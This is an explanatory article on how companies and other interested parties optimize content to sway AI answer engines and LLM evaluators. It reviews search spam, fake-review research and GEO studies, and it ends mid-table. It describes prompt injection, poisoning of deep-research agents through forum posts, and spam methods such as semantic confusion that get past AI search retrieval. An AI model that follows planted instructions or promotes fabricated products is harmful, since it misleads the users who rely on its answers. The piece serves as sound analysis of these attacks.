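# How interested parties optimize content to sway AI answer engines and evaluators

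## How AI answer engines and evaluators work, and who wants to sway them

An answer engine searches the web and has a language model write one answer, usually with citations. ChatGPT's search feature, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries that appear alongside ordinary search results) all work this way. An AI evaluator is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses among submitted items, such as papers, CVs, products or other models' answers. Both depend on text that outsiders write, and some of those outsiders are interested parties, a term that covers anyone who gains if an AI system mentions, recommends or scores something favorably.

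Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that an answer engine retrieves, cites or recommends it. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing pages or links so that a search engine ranks the pages higher. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a November 2023 paper, according to Rijo's *Explaining GEO* (2026). Marketers also use the term answer engine optimization (AEO) to mean much the same thing.

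### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone types "best antivirus for a small office" into an answer engine. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, models what happens next as a chain of stages, each partly random.

An answer engine first chooses whether to search the web, and outsiders have very little influence over that choice. In an audit by Schulte and colleagues that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. Without a search, the model answers from its training, so a page that an antivirus maker edited this morning has no effect on the answer.

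If the system does search, it rarely uses the manager's own words. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. It may send more specific queries after reviewing the first results, and it can include the user's rough location and details from earlier conversations. Google uses the term "query fan-out" for its own version, in which the model generates several related searches at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also triggers searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. The antivirus question might become "best small business antivirus 2026" plus a search on price per device. Rijo reports that Tomek Rudzki of the analytics firm Peec AI studied 5 million such queries from April 2026 and found that ChatGPT sent 2.1 per prompt, Perplexity 1.4 and Grok 6.8.

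An outsider cannot write these queries, but a well-known brand may still appear in them. Rijo also describes 27 ChatGPT conversations that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined in July 2026. In 21 of them, the first search named a brand that the user had not typed. Brands in ChatGPT's own queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. This gap suggests that established brands have an advantage, but it does not show that being named in the query caused their success, because the sample is small and a famous brand would probably do well either way.

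In the next step, retrieval, the system searches for and collects the pages the model will read. A search index returns a list of results, each with a snippet, a short piece of text from or about the page. Site owners control access to their pages at this step. To be used in Google's AI answers, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet, so a publisher can opt out by forbidding snippets. Google has also begun testing a switch that removes a whole site from its AI answers, announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. OpenAI asks sites to allow its crawler to access them.

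Ranking, the traditional focus of SEO, matters at this step too, because Google builds its AI features on its ordinary ranking systems. But Kirsten and colleagues, whose audit Martinez reviews, found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top hundred. Fan-out is probably part of the reason, since the rewritten searches return different pages than the user's own words would.

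Outsiders can also post user-generated content on pages they don't own, such as forum threads, wikis and video comments. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions through three open "deep-research" systems, which make many searches and write a long report. For the questions about antivirus software, STORM retrieved six user-written pages for at least two different questions each, OmniThink four and Co-STORM one. Anyone who can post on such a page can reach many users without knowing what any of them asked. On a topic with almost no other content (a data void), a brand-new page may be enough to reach them.

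The model then reads the retrieved text, which is often very short. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a snippet ran to about 25 words, and the three systems normally got only the snippet for Reddit threads because Reddit blocks simple page requests. A seller who adds a thirteen-word sentence to a snippet of that length supplies about a third of the text the model receives from that result. The same sentence makes up a few percent at most of a complete thread, which typically runs to between 2,000 and 19,000 characters. Systems that fetch whole pages also trim them. STORM cuts the combined text to 4,000 words, while OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three most similar to each section of its report. An outsider's influence therefore depends on where a sentence appears on the page and how closely it matches the topic.

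The model writes its answer from this material. Wan and colleagues altered web pages to test which ones models followed when sources conflicted. According to Martinez's summary, models strongly favored text that directly addressed the question, often over signs of credibility such as scientific references. Interested parties can therefore sway answers through wording. A cruder method is prompt injection, which means adding instructions to the model within the content.

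Last, the system attaches citations, which list pages as sources for the answer. Rijo reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved. A cited page also may not support the sentence next to it. Liu and colleagues audited four early engines in 2023 and found that 74.5% of citations supported the statement they accompanied. More recently, Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews insufficiently supported.

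Martinez writes the whole chain as a product:

*P*(cited) = *P*(search runs) × *P*(retrieved, if search runs) × *P*(cited, if retrieved)

If an answer engine runs a search 42% of the time, retrieves an antivirus maker's page in half of those searches, and cites the page in one of ten cases where the model reads it, the page appears as a source in about 2% of answers. A rewrite that doubles the citation rate raises that to about 4%, but the gain may disappear if the rewrite also makes the page harder to find. Most experiments cannot detect this loss because, as *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out, researchers usually give the model a fixed set of documents and assume that the edited page would still have reached it.

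The answers also change from day to day. Schulte and colleagues repeated the same prompts on four engines over 45 days and compared the sources. Only about 34% to 42% of the sources in a pair of daily lists appeared in both, so a screenshot of one favorable answer is weak evidence that any technique works.

### When the model is the judge

An evaluator is simpler. Its operator writes instructions, which may specify the criteria, scale and output format. The operator's software adds the submitted item, or several items to compare, and the model returns a score, a ranking or a choice. The same antivirus maker might have its product judged by an evaluator in an online shop, where a model compares ten product descriptions and picks one for a small office.

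The model will read the submission, so the submitter does not have to compete in a search, the stage at which most web pages drop out. The submitter also writes part of the text that the verdict depends on, and can choose its emphasis, tone and evidence.

The submitter does not have the operator's prompt. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for pushing a product up a model's ranking, builds this limit into its tests. Some of its simulated attackers have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can compute which added text raises their product. They still have to use their own instructions when they do this, because having the weights would not reveal the operator's prompt. The operator also decides the order of the items, and position is one of the strongest influences on which sources a model uses.

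Martinez lists three known weaknesses of model judges: results depend on which model judges, style affects scores, and grading becomes circular when one model both writes a text and scores it. The bias toward style is the obvious one for a submitter to exploit, since polishing a text can raise its score without improving its substance.

Answer engines and evaluators overlap in practice. When an answer engine retrieves six pages about antivirus products and picks the best product, it is also acting as an evaluator, and the sellers behind those pages are in effect competing for its recommendation.

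### Who the interested parties are

Sellers have the plainest motive, because a buyer who accepts the engine's shortlist may never see the products left off it. Even products the model recognizes can be left off. Sharma tested 112 startups and found that ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of their products when asked about them by name but mentioned them in answer to only 3.32% of general discovery questions. This is one preprint covering two models, but a gap that wide explains why companies would pay for help. Traffic from AI services is also growing, and Adobe (2026) found that their referrals to US retail sites were up 269% from a year earlier as of March 2026.

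Agencies and software firms earn money by selling that help. Publishers want citations and, above all, clicks, because a written answer can replace a visit to their site. Governments and political campaigns gain when an answer repeats their account of a disputed matter. They might achieve this through user-generated content, which Mochizuki and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found supplied around 30% of citations in answers to political queries. Authors stand to gain better reviews where a journal or conference uses a model to help judge papers, and job applicants stand to gain a place on the shortlist where an employer uses one to screen CVs. Authors and applicants mostly face evaluators, and they can try to sway them without an agency because they write the submissions themselves.

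Zhang and colleagues put the conventional SEO industry at more than $80 billion a year. A 2023 commentary in Fortune put it at $68 billion and predicted that generative AI might destroy the business. The two estimates may not count the same things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they show no sign that the industry is being destroyed.

Recent deals show the marketing business moving toward AI answers. Adobe agreed to buy Semrush, a marketing software company, for $1.9 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Adobe to Buy Marketing Platform Semrush in $1.9 Billion Deal* (2025). It completed the purchase in April 2026 and named GEO among the services it would offer. In September 2026, the two-year-old company Profound raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its value in February, as Stanciuc reported in *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to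 sell brands visibility* (2026). Profound tracks how often and in what context AI systems mention a client and its competitors. Small firms can buy a similar tool from HubSpot for $50 a month.

### Clearer, better-looking or false

Interested parties use largely the same techniques to make content clearer or better, to make it look better than it is, and to deceive the system. Adding a number to a page can do any of these. For example, an antivirus maker might state its true price per device, which helps the reader and gives the model something definite to quote. It might instead cite only the one laboratory test in which it came first, or it might invent a test.

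Researchers often sort methods into "white-hat" and "black-hat". *SAGEO Arena*, for instance, contrasts cooperative changes to content with the injection of malicious content. The selective test result fits neither label well. Martinez proposes four tests, all of which a change must pass: the facts and qualifications stay true; readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references; the page contains no hidden commands to the model; and the page is open about its commercial interest and doesn't fabricate attacks on competitors. These tests are more useful than the two labels because a smooth, harmless-looking rewrite can still fail them. However, someone has to check the facts, since the text alone can't confirm them.

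The most extreme cases are clearly manipulation. China Central Television showed an industry insider inventing a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and using software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly (Caixin Global, 2026). People in China call this "poisoning". In the United States, a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend a made-up deodorant brand over real products, which prompted Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026).

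The dispute is over practices that fall between the clearly acceptable and the clearly abusive. Many companies publish a "best of" list in their own field and put themselves first. Readers can see whose site it is, and nothing in the list need be false. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google groups low-quality lists of this kind with the abuse it works to combat. Google also encourages site owners to write pages that answer what visitors want to know, but treats a separate page for every variation of a search as spam if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. That rule depends on the owner's purpose, which is hard to judge from the page itself.

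Marketers themselves seem uneasy about the pursuit of AI citations. In *49% of marketers plan to deprioritize SEO, Typeface survey finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that 62% of more than 500 marketing leaders in the US and UK said brands trade content quality for AI citations. Typeface sells marketing software, so the figure is better evidence of marketers' mood than of how much quality has dropped.

### Retrieved, cited, mentioned, endorsed

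"Visibility" is the industry's usual word for success, and it hides at least four outcomes.

| Outcome | For the antivirus maker | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The model receives the maker's page or its snippet | The answer may not use it |
| Cited | The answer lists the page as a source | The answer may recommend a rival |
| Mentioned | The answer names the product | The mention may be a warning |
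| Endorsed | The answer recommends the product or asserts the maker's claim | The manager may not buy it |

The companies an AI answer engine cites can differ from those it mentions or recommends. According to Feedbagel's *How Self-Promotional Listicles in AI Search May Backfire and Benefit Competitors*, an analysis of 100 "best" lists from companies that sell to other businesses found that Google may cite a company's list and then recommend its competitors. Semrush found that engines also often mention brands they do not cite.

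Studies also measure different outcomes. According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), C-SEO Bench uses citation rank, while SafeGEO measures both how far a target product rises and how good the recommendations remain. An "attack success rate" is the share of test cases in which the system gives the output the manipulator wanted, but that output can be a bare mention in one paper and a first-place recommendation in another. Readers cannot compare percentages from two such studies without knowing which outcome each one counted and whether the researchers supplied the page directly to the model.

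## What search spam and fake reviews showed before AI

People were manipulating search rankings and customer reviews long before answer engines existed. Two decades of research on both shows who cheats, what they gain and how long countermeasures stay effective. The research on rankings still applies directly to Google's AI answers, which depend on its ordinary search rankings.

### How a link farm raises a page's score

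A search engine that ranks pages only by their words is easy to fool. A site can add thousands of popular keywords to its home page, in a color that visitors can't see, and turn up in searches that have nothing to do with it. PageRank, the method that Google's founders described in 1998, looks at links instead. It treats each link as a vote, and a vote counts for more when it comes from a page that has a high score itself. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula for the score *r* of a page *p*:

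*r*(*p*) = *α* × [sum of *r*(*q*)/*ω*(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*] + (1 − *α*)/*N*

Here *ω*(*q*) is the number of pages that *q* links to, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *α* is a constant, usually 0.85. At that value, each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a fixed 0.15/*N*, even if no other page links to it. The scores depend on one another, so a computer calculates them in rounds, using each round's results in the next.

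Anyone can exploit the fixed amount by creating more pages. In a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages, an antivirus maker's product page with no incoming links has a score of 0.15/1,000, or 0.00015. Multiplying every score by 1,000 for readability makes this 0.15. A rival has earned a link from a computer magazine, which has a score of 4 and links to five pages. The rival's score is 0.85 × 4/5 + 0.15 = 0.83.

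The maker then sets up a link farm of 20 empty pages that link only to its product page. The web now has 1,020 pages, so the fixed amount falls slightly to 0.147. Each farm page has that score and passes on 85% of it, which gives the product page 0.85 × 20 × 0.147 + 0.147 = 2.65. If the product page links back to the 20 farm pages and to nothing else, the score circulates inside the group and the product page reaches 9.54.

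| Links to the maker's page | Maker's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 20 farm pages | 2.65 | 0.81 |
| 20 farm pages, with links back | 9.54 | 0.81 |

The maker now outranks a rival that has a real recommendation, although nobody outside the maker's company has linked to the maker's page. On the real web the fixed amount is far smaller, so a spammer needs many more pages, but software can produce them cheaply.

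Engineers originally expected PageRank to resist this kind of abuse, since a local change to the links barely changes scores across the web. Gyöngyi and colleagues checked this on 31 million sites from the 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each group. Gyöngyi then judged the sites by hand, after watching professional spam hunters at work. Of the sites he could classify, almost 20% were spam in the second-highest group and half were spam in the ninth and tenth groups.

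### Spreading trust from checked sites

TrustRank, the remedy that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, keeps PageRank's formula but changes which sites receive the fixed amount. People check a small set of "seed" sites, and only those that pass get a share. Every other site can gain trust only through a chain of links from one of those sites. In the antivirus example, the 20 farm pages would each score zero, so their links would add nothing to the product page's score.

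The method relies on the observation that people who run good sites seldom link to bad ones. To allow for mistakes, it reduces trust with each step away from a seed. A site with hundreds of outgoing links also passes only a small share of its trust through each one, because its owner probably chose them with less care.

Good seeds should lead to as much of the web as possible, so the researchers ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favors sites that link out widely. The top of that list was full of spam. Spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a hand-edited catalog of websites, partly to attract links. The researchers removed sites that no major web directory listed, checked 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand, and kept 178, each run by an identifiable institution such as a university, a government body or a company.

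Those 178 seeds were enough to clear almost all the spam from the top five groups. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second group down by seven groups on average. The benefit was much smaller in the lower groups. If a search engine had accepted only the sites in TrustRank's top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites it accepted would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. It would also have excluded 45% of the good sites in the sample.

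TrustRank also cannot assess a site without incoming links. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had none, and all of them scored zero, so the scores could not distinguish an honest new shop from a new link farm. The researchers considered this tolerable because such sites rank low anyway. That reasoning is weaker in a data void, where even a low-ranked page may be read.

The other weakness is a link from a good site to a bad one. Spammers can get such links by posting on an unmoderated message board. They can also build a "honey pot", a useful resource such as a copy of some software documentation, which attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. In the paper's example of seven web pages, one such link gives a bad page a higher trust score than two of the four good pages. Forum threads create much the same problem for the deep-research systems described earlier, because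 a site's good reputation can extend to text a stranger has just posted there. *Topical TrustRank*, a refinement from 2006, still acknowledged that no method detects every kind of spam at once.

### A year of searching for the "best" product

Many product-review sites earn money through affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. This income depends on attracting readers, so a site can gain more from ranking first in searches for "best headphones" than from testing headphones.

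For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues wrote 7,392 queries in the form "best" plus a type of product, from headphones to anvils. They collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. As a baseline, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a basic word-matching formula to a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

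Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results on Startpage, 42% on Bing and 41% on DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% on ChatNoir and only 2.35% in the collection as a whole. Some of this difference has causes other than spam. The queries ask for reviews, which are more likely than other pages to carry affiliate links, and ChatNoir found fewer reviews (39% of its results, against 54% on Startpage). The paper's abstract overstates the finding when it says that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, since the share was below half on every engine.

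Pages closer to the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and the average number of links. Higher-ranked pages were also longer and more repetitive. These are averages over a huge number of pages, and the number of affiliate links on a single page is a poor guide to where it will rank. The more likely explanation for the pattern is that owners who stood to earn commissions worked harder on their rankings. The links themselves probably did not raise the pages' positions.

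The researchers also sorted the most common sites by hand. On Startpage they counted one authentic review site, four spam sites, 14 magazines, for which reviews are usually a sideline, and seven "review farms", which mass-produce low-effort lists of products. DuckDuckGo had 19 spam sites. The two sorters disagreed 12 times about whether a site was a review farm or belonged in a better or worse category, and each time they chose the more favorable category. Some of the spam sites had first looked like legitimate review pages and later switched to copied Amazon search results.

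Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study period, some aimed at product reviews. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect and entirely removed several spam sites from the results. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetized pages fell sharply after September, then fell by a smaller amount after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Persistent sites such as findthisbest.com often disappeared after an update, at least for a while. On Bing, the same number fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a much higher level, and the researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted deliberately.

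The answer to the title's question is mixed. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, but the text of the pages became more repetitive on all three engines. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a constant struggle in which gains are mostly short-lived. Their data end before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and don't show how well Google's ranking performs now.

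### Who posts fake reviews

In February 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, and some of them were the books' authors and publishers. Cases this clear are rare, because a fake review is supposed to read like a real one. To look for differences, Ott and colleagues hired people to write fake hotel reviews, and noticed that the genuine reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. But the hired writers had never been to the hotel, whereas an employee writing a fake review would know its layout.

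*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites in October 2011, rather than judging individual reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night there through Expedia in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much more expensive on Expedia, and the risk of exposure was higher because the reviewer had to pay by credit card. The sample covered 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large US cities, with about 350,000 reviews on TripAdvisor and 124,000 on Expedia.

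For each hotel, the researchers subtracted the share of bad reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, then tested whether this gap was wider for hotels whose rivals had more reason to cheat. This method accounts for TripAdvisor's generally harsher reviewers (3.52 stars on average, against 3.95 on Expedia) and for any difference in quality between hotels with close competitors and hotels without them.

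Having another hotel within half a kilometer widened the gap in one- and two-star reviews by 1.9 percentage points. In a fuller analysis, a neighbor widened the gap by 3.0 points, plus 1.7 if it was independent of any chain and minus 2.5 if its owner had several hotels. Hotels also seemed to post favorable reviews of themselves. The gap in five-star reviews was 2.4 points wider for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points narrower for hotels whose owner had several.

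For a typical hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, these estimates imply that an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to that independent hotel would have about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

Mayzlin and colleagues argue that an owner with several hotels has more to lose from faking reviews, because a fake review helps one hotel but a scandal can hurt all of them. When TripAdvisor caught an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland soliciting positive reviews, it put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group, even though they did not share a brand name.

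The positive reviews could also mean that TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The negative reviews are harder to explain without fakes, because guests on one site would have to dislike a hotel more than guests on the other do because of who owns the building next door. The method measures only differences between types of hotel, so it cannot show how many fake reviews TripAdvisor had overall.

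Yelp's software filters out reviews that it flags as suspicious. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used those reviews as a stand-in for fraud. Yelp had filtered roughly 16% of its restaurant reviews. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when their reputation was weak, either because they had few reviews or because they had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants cheated less, and restaurants facing more competition received more unfavorable fake reviews. Because the filter makes mistakes, these patterns could partly reflect which reviews the software tends to flag. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation, and found support for the same conclusions.

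### What a fake review costs and earns

Requiring reviewers to buy the product makes fake reviews more expensive, but sellers can cover the expense. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found sellers doing this in private Facebook groups, although the practice is illegal. Between March and October 2020, the researchers identified about 23 such groups on an average day. Each group had around 16,000 members and received 568 review requests a day, on average. Sellers asked members to buy a product on Amazon and leave a five-star review, then refunded the price. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid the reviewer extra, an average of $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labeled the review a "Verified Purchase".

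Research assistants joined the groups and picked out roughly 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, which the researchers then tracked on Amazon. The products already averaged 4.4 stars when the recruiting began, and only 94 were in their first month on sale. But almost none came from well-known brands, and their sales had been falling in the weeks before.

The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then began to fall after about two weeks. The weekly number of reviews nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The products also ranked higher in Amazon's search results for several weeks, so the reviews helped shoppers find them as well as persuading them to buy. These before-and-after figures don't prove that the fake reviews caused the extra sales, since a seller may run other promotions at the same time. To test that, the researchers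 used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy, and concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought fakes, but it took more than 100 days on average. By then the rise in ratings had faded and the sellers had made the extra sales. A penalty that late takes away little of the profit. The same is true of a Google update that comes after a spam site has had months of visitors.

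Economists had disagreed about whether fake reviews hurt buyers. Mayzlin and colleagues describe two models from 2006. In one, makers of worse products spend more on fake reviews, and buyers make worse choices as a result. In the other, makers of better products may spend more, so fake reviews work like advertising and can help buyers find good products. The Amazon data fit the first model better. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for newer products, which suggests that the products were worse than customers had expected.

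Several of these findings also apply to interested parties in AI search. An unknown company with close rivals and no other brands to protect has the most to gain from cheating and the least to lose. Posting a comment on a forum that an answer engine reads takes less effort than posting on TripAdvisor did, and much less than buying and refunding a product. Owners with many hotels cheated less, but their restraint depended on someone being able to trace a fake to its source.

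### Does old search spam work on AI?

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested whether spam that had worked on Google would also get through to AI search. They ran 11,800 Google queries, each either a trending search term or a term for illegal goods and content, and saved the top 50 results for each. From these results they collected 1,000 spam sites and paired each with the query that returned it.

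The set contains 200 examples of each of five methods. Two of them, link farms and keyword stuffing, are familiar. Cloaking shows one page to the search engine's crawler and another to visitors. Redirection exploits a weakness in a reputable site to send its visitors to the spammer's page. "Semantic confusion" hides promotions for illicit products inside legitimate text copied from elsewhere.

The researchers then ran each query three times on nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and several open-source tools, and recorded where the spam site dropped out.

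| Stage | Share of arriving spam stopped | Left from 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | 15 |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | 2 |

In total the systems blocked 99.78% of the spam, most of it during retrieval. One reason is that they rewrite queries before searching. When the researchers ran the rewritten queries on Google, 98.16% failed to bring up the original spam site. Even tiny edits to the wording cut the spammers' success to about one in ten, because much old spam targets an exact phrase. The systems also tend to favor well-known domains. The share of authoritative links was nearly 50% higher on ChatGPT than on Google.

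The 99.78% figure probably overstates how well AI search resists spam. Every site in the set had already succeeded on Google for that exact query, so Google's failure rate on the set is necessarily 100%. The set also includes no honest pages from the same results. A harmless page in 40th place on Google might well drop out too when an AI system rewords the query and reads fewer results. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the blocking was a response to spam.

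Some of the blocking was clearly accidental. ChatGPT let no spam through, but it never searched for 75.8% of the queries. In more than two-thirds of those cases it misclassified the query as a statement, and in the rest it refused on safety grounds. Two of the open-source tools, Khoj and Perplexica, blocked nearly all the spam at retrieval. But in a separate check, more than 60% of the links they returned were unreliable because the tools had made up web addresses, and a made-up link counts as spam avoided. The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are also now several generations old.

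Results varied by system and method, but keyword stuffing never succeeded. Semantic confusion did best, and on Komo, a smaller commercial engine, about 4.5% of the sites using it appeared among the answer's sources. Text copied from a real article gives a model something relevant to read, unlike a bare list of keywords. The preference for well-known domains has the same flaw as TrustRank, because a spammer can benefit from a trusted site's reputation by hijacking the site or commenting on it.

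Chen and colleagues then tested methods designed for AI search. They built 450 websites, each promoting a different invented brand of the same type of product. Fifty were plain, fifty used semantic confusion, the most successful of the old methods, and the other seven groups of fifty each used one new method. If the method made no difference, each group would supply about 11% of the test pages that a system retrieved. On Perplexity, pages with paragraphs cut to half the usual length supplied 28%, and pages stuffed with guesses at the system's rewritten queries supplied 20%. Plain pages supplied 7%, and pages using semantic confusion supplied none.

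The paper's "success rates" are shares of the test pages' appearances, so they don't show how often a manipulated page would succeed on the open web. Each system was told to search only the researchers' own domain, so the test pages didn't compete with anyone else's. Results also differed between systems. Pages with short paragraphs made up 65% of the test pages retrieved by GPT Researcher, an open-source tool, but did worse than plain pages on STORM. The models from OpenAI and Google refused to open any of the test sites.

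## Writing pages to be retrieved and cited

Spam written for older search engines mostly fails on AI search, so publishers have looked for other ways to change their pages. The first experiments, in 2023, reported large gains from rewriting. Later studies found much smaller ones, and the newest suggest that much of the difference between pages arises in retrieval, before the model chooses what to cite.

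### The first GEO experiment

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) tested how rewriting a web page changes the answer an AI engine gives. The researchers built a simple answer engine that passed the text of the top five Google results for a question to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. For each question, they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and compared the answers before and after.

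They tried nine kinds of rewrite. Five mainly changed the style: a more authoritative tone, simpler language, better fluency, rarer words or more technical terms. The other four added statistics, quotations, references to sources, or keywords from the question. The test set, GEO-bench, has 10,000 questions, including real Google and Bing searches, Oxford essay questions and questions that GPT-4 made up. The researchers measured their results on 1,000 of them. (The 2026 benchmark for product rankings has the same name but is a different test.)

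In a list of search results, a page's position is a reasonable measure of its visibility. In a written answer, one source might supply half the text and another a single clause. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore counted the words credited to each source and gave less weight to later sentences:

visibility of source *c* = [sum of |*s*| × *e*^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) over all sentences *s* that cite *c*] / [total words in the answer]

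Here |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its position in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. The scores are then scaled to total 100% across all the sources in an answer.

Suppose an answer about antivirus software has three sentences. The first has 20 words and cites a computer magazine. The second has 12 words and cites an antivirus maker. The third has 18 words and cites both the maker and a rival, who get credit for nine words each. The weights for the three sentences are *e*^(−1/3) = 0.717, *e*^(−2/3) = 0.513 and *e*^(−1) = 0.368.

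| Source | Credited words | Weighted words | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 20 | 20 × 0.717 = 14.3 | 52.9% |
| Maker | 12 + 9 = 21 | 12 × 0.513 + 9 × 0.368 = 9.5 | 34.9% |
| Rival | 9 | 9 × 0.368 = 3.3 | 12.2% |

The maker has one more credited word than the magazine but much lower visibility, because its words come later in the answer. The scaling cancels out the division by the answer's 50 words.

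With five sources, an average page gets about a fifth of the visibility, and the unedited pages scored 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Statistics raised it to 25.2%, better fluency to 24.7% and references to 24.6%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial engine, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%, and keyword stuffing again lowered it. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%. They took this as a sign that GEO could help small publishers.

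An honest publisher could not copy some of these rewrites. In one of the paper's examples, the model edited an article about robots and jobs to claim "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. The 70% figure is a new factual claim, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe such edits as adding no substantial new information. A publisher who added it without a source would be making up evidence.

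### The same rewrites, scored by rank

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, retested eight of the nine rewrites, leaving out keyword stuffing. They added two methods of their own: a rewrite that combined the others, and a short summary placed above the original text. Their test set has about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. GPT-4o mini read the documents for each query and either answered the question or recommended five products. The researchers recorded how many places earlier the model cited a document after the change.

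Only 3 of 54 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, all for products rather than questions. (The paper reports 54 comparisons, but its results cover ten methods in six domains, which makes 60.) The summary helped in retail and video games, and the combined rewrite helped in retail. No method reliably helped on a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where every method lowered the average rank of retail products.

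In retail, the summary gained 0.36 places on average and the combined rewrite 0.18. The summary's effect varied widely, with 61.0% of products staying where they were, 26.2% moving up and 12.8% moving down. A seller who tried it on one product would probably see no change, and might see the product move down.

Placing a retail document first among those the model read gained it 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the summary. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential, because a search engine's ranking normally sets this order. However, they moved the document themselves, whereas a publisher would have to earn the top position, so the figure measures the effect of being first, not the likely gain from SEO work. All these results also come from one party acting alone, and the gains shrink as others adopt the same method.

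### Why the two studies disagree

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, and the antivirus example shows how this could happen. Suppose the maker rewrites its page and the model writes 24 words about it in the second sentence instead of 12. The maker's visibility rises from 34.9% to 47.0%, a relative gain of about a third. But the order of citations is still magazine, maker, rival, so C-SEO Bench would record no gain.

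They go too far when they add that the position-adjusted scores in the original study generally fell. Quotations raised those scores from 19.3% to 27.2%, almost as much as they raised plain word counts, which went from 19.5% to 27.8%. The position weights are too mild to turn a word count into a measure of rank, because a word in the last sentence counts for more than a third as much as a word in the first, however long the answer is.

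Two later studies retested the original rewrites and make it easier to see how the choice of measure affects the results. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, kept the word-based measure but used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, measured the citation rate, the share of test questions for which the answer cites the page at all. The table compares their results with the original ones and with C-SEO Bench's results for web questions.

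| Rewrite | Visibility, GPT-3.5 | Visibility, Gemini 2.5 | Places gained, GPT-4o mini | Citation rate, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
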